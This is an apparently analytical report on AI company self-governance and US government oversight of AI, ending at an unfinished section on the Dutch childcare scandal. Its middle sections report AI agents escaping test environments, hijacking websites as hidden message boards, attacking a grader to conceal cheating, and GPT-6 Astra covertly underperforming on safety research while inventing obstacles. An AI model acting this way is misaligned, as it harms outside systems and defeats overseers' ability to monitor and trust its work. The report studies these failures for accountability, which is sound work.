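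Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left release decisions to unnamed senior decision-makers. The company promised not to release a model if its risk was high, and to stop developing it if the risk was critical. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him to block a release.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, a model could go out if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for certain dangerous information and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. Such limits leave checkers little discretion, but xAI chose both the tests and the limits, and a model that lies 49% of the time would have passed.

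### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a model in-house for months before customers see it, for instance to write code or run experiments on the company's own computers. Anthropic argues in its August report that several kinds of misaligned behaviour are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of a model than through customers' use. The report therefore covers some unreleased models, and describes a review before internal deployment and the monitoring that follows it. The November pause, by contrast, applies to general release.

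OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers internal use, but the legal framework applies mainly to models the company deploys externally. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much can depend on decisions made far below the chief executive. In late June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation that later led to the attack. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", according to company material cited by Not For Private Gain. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about earlier escapes.

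OpenAI has since put more checks on this stage. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security for the company's research and wider monitoring of models' reasoning. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That would move the first important decision from the launch to the training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the proposal into rules.

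Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach certain capability levels in AI research. The company could apparently use a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as hacking skill, internally without the same review.

### Changing the rules

A company that can rewrite its framework can change the standard a model has to meet. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides on them, as with releases. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have traditionally proposed changes for the board to approve after consulting the trust. Google revises its own framework.

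OpenAI went more than 16 months without updating the Preparedness Framework, although it had promised a review at least once a year. Anthropic has revised its policy much more often, moving from version 3.2 at the end of April 2026 to version 3.4 in early July. Frequent revision keeps the rules closer to what models can do, but makes it harder to hold the company to them. For example, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons before judging the models in its August report. Both changes may have been improvements, and the report lists them openly, but the same company set the thresholds and decided whether the models had crossed them.

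The table compares the three main companies. The entries for Google DeepMind follow its framework of September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the risk | Staff and invited outside testers | Staff and invited outside testers | Staff and invited outside testers |
| Judges the risk | Safety Advisory Group advises, chief executive decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (under earlier versions) | Internal governance bodies |
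| Can stop a release | Chief executive, or the foundation's committee | Chief executive, or the board | Google's management |
| Publishes the findings | The company | The company, plus outside reviews that it can redact | The company |
| Appoints and can dismiss the checkers | Management for staff, the foundation for the committee | Management for staff; trustees elect their successors | Management |
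| Pays for the checking | The company, which also funds the foundation's oversight | The company; trustees have no financial stake in it | Google |
| Covers internal use | Yes, but the legal framework mostly does not | Yes, in its risk reports | Only large-scale use at certain levels of AI research ability |
| Can change the framework | Management | The board, after consulting the trust | Google |

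## Have AI companies' internal safety checks held under pressure?

Internal checks at OpenAI and Anthropic have interrupted training and held back at least one finished model. In other cases, the company has dismissed the checkers, closed their team, or changed or reinterpreted the rule they were meant to apply. Most of the evidence comes from these two companies, which seem to publish more about their failures than their rivals do.

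### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, which formally gave it unusual power over a chief executive. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, as Stokel-Walker recounts, and he was back four days after his dismissal.

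OpenAI says the dispute was not about safety. The new board hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm concluded that the previous board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report.

If the review is right, the episode reveals little about whether directors would stop a dangerous model. It does show how weak a board can be when staff and investors both oppose it. Employees can take their skills to a rival, so directors who insist on their legal rights may have no company left to oversee. The foundation that now controls OpenAI could face the same threat of mass departures.

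### The safety teams OpenAI closed

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

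OpenAI replied that it was moving the work into its other research groups, and Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in February 2026 when it closed its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who promoted its stated mission to staff and the public. It called the change a routine reorganisation, moved the members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

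Neither team could block a release, so closing them did not remove a formal check. Spreading safety researchers across a company can also make sense, because it puts them close to the people building the models. But they then answer to managers with other goals, and outsiders can't easily tell how much safety work continues. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether OpenAI kept its computing promise, because it never published the relevant figures.

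### Disputes about what the rules require

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that, under OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Gallagher's account comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses OpenAI of breaking its rules. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report for the model that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

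OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI may well have meant what it now says it meant. But under that reading, the safeguards depend on a model's ability to act independently, which the company can't measure reliably. The less it knows about that ability, the easier it is to release the model without the safeguards. No outside body could settle the argument before the release.

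Precise limits don't prevent this kind of dispute. A week after xAI set its 50% limit on lying, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher points out that a model acting on its own might need honesty even more than a chatbot does.

Google's dispute was over what counts as a new model. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had done further tests and found the update safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document.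 Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, but this is an inference from the timing.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic openly removed the promise to pause from its scaling policy. Co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the change, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while rivals raced ahead, according to Firstpost.

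Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating delay, and the staff who measured the risk knew this. Karnofsky does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. He may be right, but Moore and colleagues found that people are poor judges of how much a conflict of interest has affected them.

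According to Karnofsky, a strict rule can make a company less honest about risk, because an honest answer has such serious consequences for the company. A looser rule reduces those consequences, but it also means that an honest warning may change nothing. Anthropic's later reports are fairly candid, which is some evidence that a looser rule makes honesty easier, though the company might have published them under the old policy too.

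Critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the rewrite in July 2024, arguing that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient because investors would not fund a developer that let safety promises reduce its returns. Anthropic had also kept its promises from becoming legally enforceable. Shortly before California's safety law took effect, it published a separate compliance document that defines levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, attaches no binding safeguards to them.

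### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of self-reporting

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only OpenAI could see what they had been doing inside its network. The break-in therefore tested whether a developer would notice and report its own failure.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let testing resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

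Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

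OpenAI admitted its part in the attack within about a day of discovering it, but roughly eight weeks after its staff had seen the first warning. It has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on those tests. The company has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

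OpenAI's first public account was incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but the timeline it published in August shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI also wrote in July that the agents were looking for the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later read about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could hide their cheating.

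OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. The access was unusually generous, and METR praised it as a precedent for independent investigations. But the dates excluded the warning in May and the decision to resume testing in early July, the most important events for judging OpenAI's own oversight.

### The incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki in the spring and used it as a message board. Two outside researchers found about 15,000 edits by searching the open web (Stan 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). OpenAI knew about the incident but had not disclosed it. Its 28 July update on the Hugging Face attack mentioned a few other cases in which models had used exposed login details, but not the wiki.

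Seetharaman and Satter (2026) made the wiki incident public on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised that within weeks it would have a framework for disclosing such events. Constantin adds that the European code of practice OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but not this kind. Some of OpenAI's investigators had reportedly wanted to look more closely at the German activity. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged them, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*.

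On 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported more cases found by outsiders. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and it warned the agencies concerned. The agents do not appear to have exposed any non-public information. Separately, the AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described the cases. Altman replied to complaints about the delays by saying that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

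The two main incidents exposed different weaknesses. OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. It knew about the wiki incident but kept quiet, which better monitoring would not have fixed.

Outsiders also miss things, because they can find only what agents do on systems outside the company. In the days after the Hugging Face attack, the agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Outsiders would probably never have discovered this if OpenAI had not published it.

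### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what each researcher had done.

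The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and says OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

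Wang's case seems different. She says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an error by OpenAI's IT department, and reported it within minutes. Her account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers. The commentary also points out that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days before the dismissals.

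Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, but it may have good reasons to keep a personnel case private. Companies need rules on confidential information, and an employee can break them while doing valuable safety work. Still, employees who talk to outside reviewers are vulnerable, because their employer can always argue that they shared too much.

The dismissals could weaken OpenAI's oversight even if they were justified. The three researchers fear that the company's handling of the dismissals has discouraged others from raising concerns. Some of Boeing's checkers were similarly afraid to report pressure. OpenAI could make employees less afraid to raise concerns by stating exactly what they may tell an outside evaluator, and by letting someone other than management judge alleged breaches.

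### Companies that published damaging findings

The strongest evidence for self-policing is that companies have published findings they could have kept to themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, even though its main argument still supported "very low".

The same report disclosed that some of Anthropic's agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while having access to sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to reveal them all. He found the report mildly reassuring, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst, which outsiders cannot check from the report alone.

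Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes more failures. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests, which Anthropic found only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. Automated monitors also flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. A desire to keep training going could explain these dismissals, but so could overwork.

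In an experiment that would be very hard for outsiders to run, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The company takes this as evidence that its efforts to remove faulty tasks have worked, which is plausible, though the conclusion also favors Anthropic.

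### Training and releases that companies stopped

Companies have also stopped work on safety grounds. The table covers cases from 2026 that the companies confirmed in their own publications or statements.

| Company | When | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model was cheating to earn rewards |
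| Anthropic | April | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them |
| OpenAI | July–August | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | August | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests |
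| OpenAI | September | Paused training of its latest models | Agents exceeding their instructions, including on government websites |
| OpenAI | September | Dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Signs of unauthorised behaviour |

These decisions required sacrifices. OpenAI reported expensive delays to its research, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Anthropic's first two interventions are especially good evidence that its internal checks held, because they came before the summer's public scandals. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using.

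OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the model's tendency to take unauthorised actions. The internal process worked much as it should in this case.

OpenAI's summer pause is harder to credit to the safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework required the company to slow down once a model might have critical hacking ability, and it did. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks before, so nobody can tell how closely OpenAI would have followed the framework without it.

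Competition may also have been weaker than usual. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Pausing puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals pause too. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Adler welcomed the pauses but said the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, not "ad hoc decisions".

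Public statements were a poor guide to these pauses while they were happening. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, the company revealed that it had paused some of its riskier training. The statements are compatible because the pause covered only part of the work, but the first could easily have given readers the wrong impression.

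### What public disclosure can show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023, using only information the companies had made public. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average for that promise was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

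The scores are best read as a measure of how much evidence companies gave the public. A company that scored zero may have had excellent security and published nothing about it, while another could score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignored. A low score is still a fair criticism of a company that expects the public to trust its promises.

OpenAI ranked first in 2025 but kept quiet about the German wiki in 2026, which shows the limits of such a ranking. Companies also disclose selectively. A published failure is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent one, but a report that lists no failures could mean that there were none, that the company missed them or that it left them out.

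Disclosure makes later criticism possible. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly because OpenAI had published the awkward passage about its safeguards. Critics have less evidence to use against a company that publishes less, so counting public accusations would make secretive companies look safer than open ones.

### Relying on models to do safety work

AI companies increasingly use their own models to check their models. OpenAI's monitoring system sends suspicious activity to automated investigators, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic uses its models to look for weaknesses in the test environments that are supposed to contain them. Some automation is unavoidable because people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. But a company that relies on a model for these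 checks needs to know that the model is performing them as well as it can.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed on safety research. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. They gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, and it did not disclose that its work on the safety version was worse.

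The gap was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. Some safety research, such as teaching a model to evade a monitor so that researchers can improve the monitor, looks harmful out of context. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The researchers would at least have known to find another way to do the work, whereas hidden underperformance could lead them to drop a good idea because it seemed to fail.

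OpenAI's usual checks gave little warning. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and at launch the company had described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Yet Sol showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of research. Astra may still be better behaved in the ways OpenAI tested before launch, but those tests did not cover whether it would work equally hard on safety.

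OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause. The result comes from one model and one set of tasks, so it doesn't show how much safety research has suffered. It still creates a problem for separation of functions, because a safety team can have its own boss and budget and still rely on the same model as the team it checks. The safety team could regularly repeat OpenAI's comparison or use another developer's model for some of its work, though that model might have the same fault.

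## How well do government agencies police the AI they use themselves?

When an AI company's internal checks fail, customers can leave and a regulator can fine it. Government agencies face less pressure, because people can't take a benefit claim to a rival tax office and any fine comes out of public money. US agencies now have detailed rules for checking their own AI, but officials can exempt a tool from most of them by deciding that it isn't risky enough to need them. In two of the worst failures of automated government, in Australia and the Netherlands, government lawyers had identified serious problems years before ministers admitted them.

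### Why one agency struggles to control another

In their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal considered public goals that require one agency to change the behaviour of another. They thought this was usually harder than regulating a private company.

*Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) gives four reasons why government agencies are harder to regulate than private organizations. First, a regulator often can't cut off an agency's money. Federal officials could threaten a private hospital's Medicare payments, for example, but veterans' hospitals had their own budget from Congress. Second, agencies have goals that compete with the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities because its mission was to supply cheap electricity.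 Third, a regulator has no control over another agency's staff or structure. Fourth, agencies have allies elsewhere in government, and courts are reluctant to settle disputes between two parts of the executive branch.

Koppell objects that Wilson and Rachal looked only at public bodies. Private companies might be just as hard to regulate, and regulators of private industry have competing goals too. When Koppell compared a small number of published case studies of both kinds, the differences were not dramatic.

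In a much larger comparison, *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), Konisky and Teodoro studied how well 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals obeyed the US Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and how well 4,277 water utilities obeyed the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The table shows how public facilities compared with similar private ones, after adjustments for factors such as past violations and local poverty.

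| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any air rule | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
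| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are smaller than they appear from the percentages. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke at least one air pollution rule in a typical year, and public ownership raised that figure by only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large polluter, public facilities still did slightly worse, but the gap could have been due to chance.

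They attribute the results to politics on both sides. A public manager who needs money for cleaner equipment must persuade politicians and voters, while a private company can often raise its prices. A regulator that punishes another public body risks losing if that body appeals to its allies in the legislature. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warns against concluding that governments should simply sell these services, since private owners may be less accountable. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest other remedies, including subsidies for compliance and better incentives for regulators.

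These regulators were separate from the bodies they checked and had legal powers over them. If even they fined public facilities less often, an agency's own officials will probably find it hard to be strict with their colleagues. AI tools are also newer than water treatment, so officials have fewer agreed standards to cite when they want to say no.

### Chief AI officers with two jobs

The White House budget office sets the rules for how most US agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, who must both promote AI across the agency and oversee the agency's compliance with the rules on risk. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's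 auditor, describes a similar double role for the Pentagon's chief AI officer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that an ambitious officer will favour adoption over caution, because agencies must track adoption and caution is much harder to measure. There is still a practical case for combining the roles. An officer who promotes AI should hear about new tools early, and a small agency may have only one person with the necessary expertise.

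The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that many uses are high-impact, including face recognition by police, medical diagnosis and decisions about benefits. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the tool, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. If the agency can't meet the requirements, it must stop using the tool.

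Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, but the reviewer can't block that decision. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for what the tool is meant to achieve. A manager under pressure to clear a backlog of claims could therefore decide whether software for clearing it is safe.

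The chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the requirements. The officer must first conclude in writing that meeting them would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver.

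These conditions are fairly demanding, but the budget office that enforces them is also telling agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gives the public no legal rights, so someone harmed by a badly tested tool would have to sue on other grounds. It also doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

### What agencies reported

By early 2026, 41 federal agencies had listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They rated 445 of these as high-impact. For more than 85% of the high-impact tools already in use, the agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards. Some of those safeguards may have existed anyway, but nobody outside the agencies could check.

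Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies did. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every required field for the 90 high-impact tools it was using and retired four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any tool that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact tool had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of justice, health, commerce, transportation and homeland security had not published an update.

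Other agencies reclassified their tools. The Energy Department had rated two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency had given a records system the same rating. Around the deadline, both agencies decided that these tools were not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may well have been right for an office assistant, but the timing raises the question of whether the agencies made the change to avoid the requirements.

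Hardly any agencies used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool, although it didn't rate the tool as high-impact. The low number doesn't show that agencies met the rules, because they can avoid all the requirements more easily by ruling that a tool isn't high-impact. Unlike a waiver, that ruling doesn't need renewing every year.

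Agencies across the government listed 110 AI uses that fall into a category presumed to be high-impact but that officials had ruled were not. Many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Suppose software gives a benefit claim a high fraud score, and an official reads the score before stopping the payment. The agency can say the official made the decision, even if the official almost always follows the score. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, says it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

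GAO has mostly examined whether agencies follow good procedures. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges them to collect lessons from buying AI and apply them to later purchases. In another report, GAO warns that without more direction on privacy, agencies' use of AI is more likely to disclose sensitive data. These findings are useful, but the public can't learn from them whether a particular tool works or whom it harms.

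### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security has some of the government's most intrusive AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department rated 35 of its law enforcement uses of AI high-impact.

In March 2025 the department moved to eliminate its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, along with two ombudsman offices that handled complaints about immigration. The civil rights office had about 150 employees, and a 2023 policy had given it a role in reviewing new uses of face recognition. A spokesperson said the offices often acted as "internal adversaries" that slowed operations. After advocacy groups sued, the department said the offices would continue to perform their legally required duties, but with far fewer staff.

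An internal adversary can be valuable, judging by Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates. The civil rights office belonged to the department and its head reported to the secretary, so it was never fully independent and was easy to cut.

About two months later, in May 2025, immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January 2026 inventory rated the app as high-impact, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not finished its impact assessment and had no appeal process for people who thought the app had misidentified them. A fully staffed civil rights office might not have prevented this, but raising such objections was part of its job.

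The same inventory listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 others that officials had exempted even though they fell into categories presumed to be high-impact. One exempted tool, made by the software company Palantir, helps officers find people to arrest. The Department of Homeland Security said the tool's output was limited to address data and was not a principal basis for any significant decision. Even if an address doesn't determine whom officers are looking for, an incorrect one could send them to the wrong home. The department had over 40% of the government's exemptions of this kind but only about 11% of its high-impact uses. This may be partly because so much police work falls into the presumed categories.

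The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing information on high-impact tools. But ICE had moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the "pilot" stage and deleted the entries on its safeguards. Small, short pilots are exempt from the requirements. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted its earlier entries on the app's safeguards.

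Other changes were more encouraging. The department reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to go into hiding. ICE did not publish its reasons, so other agencies can't learn much from the decision.

GAO had reviewed the January inventory and found that it contained the required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out, however, that the entries contain little information about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. The safeguard entries for ICE's licence-plate reader all read "in-progress" before ICE deleted them.

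The department's inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. In 2026 the inspector general examined face recognition at airport checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration. The audit found that the company that supplied the equipment could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency knowing, according to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* (Kimery, 2026). *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) describes the audit's published summary.

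That audit is good evidence for having a checker with inside access and a separate duty to report. But inspectors general have less job security than they appear to. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, though not the one at Homeland Security.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was a simple calculation without machine learning. From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system often spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

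Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation spread the income evenly across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing, so it produced a debt for benefits the person was entitled to. The person then had to prove the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

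Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, warned in late 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. The proposal sent to ministers the following year said the scheme needed no change in the law. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the scheme but did not declare it unlawful. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes later found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman.

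Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept sending out debt notices. In 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

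A lawsuit ended the practice. Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that the method was unlawful, and in November the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded the case. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Relatives told the royal commission about people who had killed themselves after receiving debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

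The scheme had several reviewers with some independence, and most of those who looked closely at the law judged its legality correctly. None of them could stop it, and officials kept the most damaging advice from the public. The US rules might not have stopped it either, because M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A federal agency could therefore introduce a similar calculation without treating it as AI.

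### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

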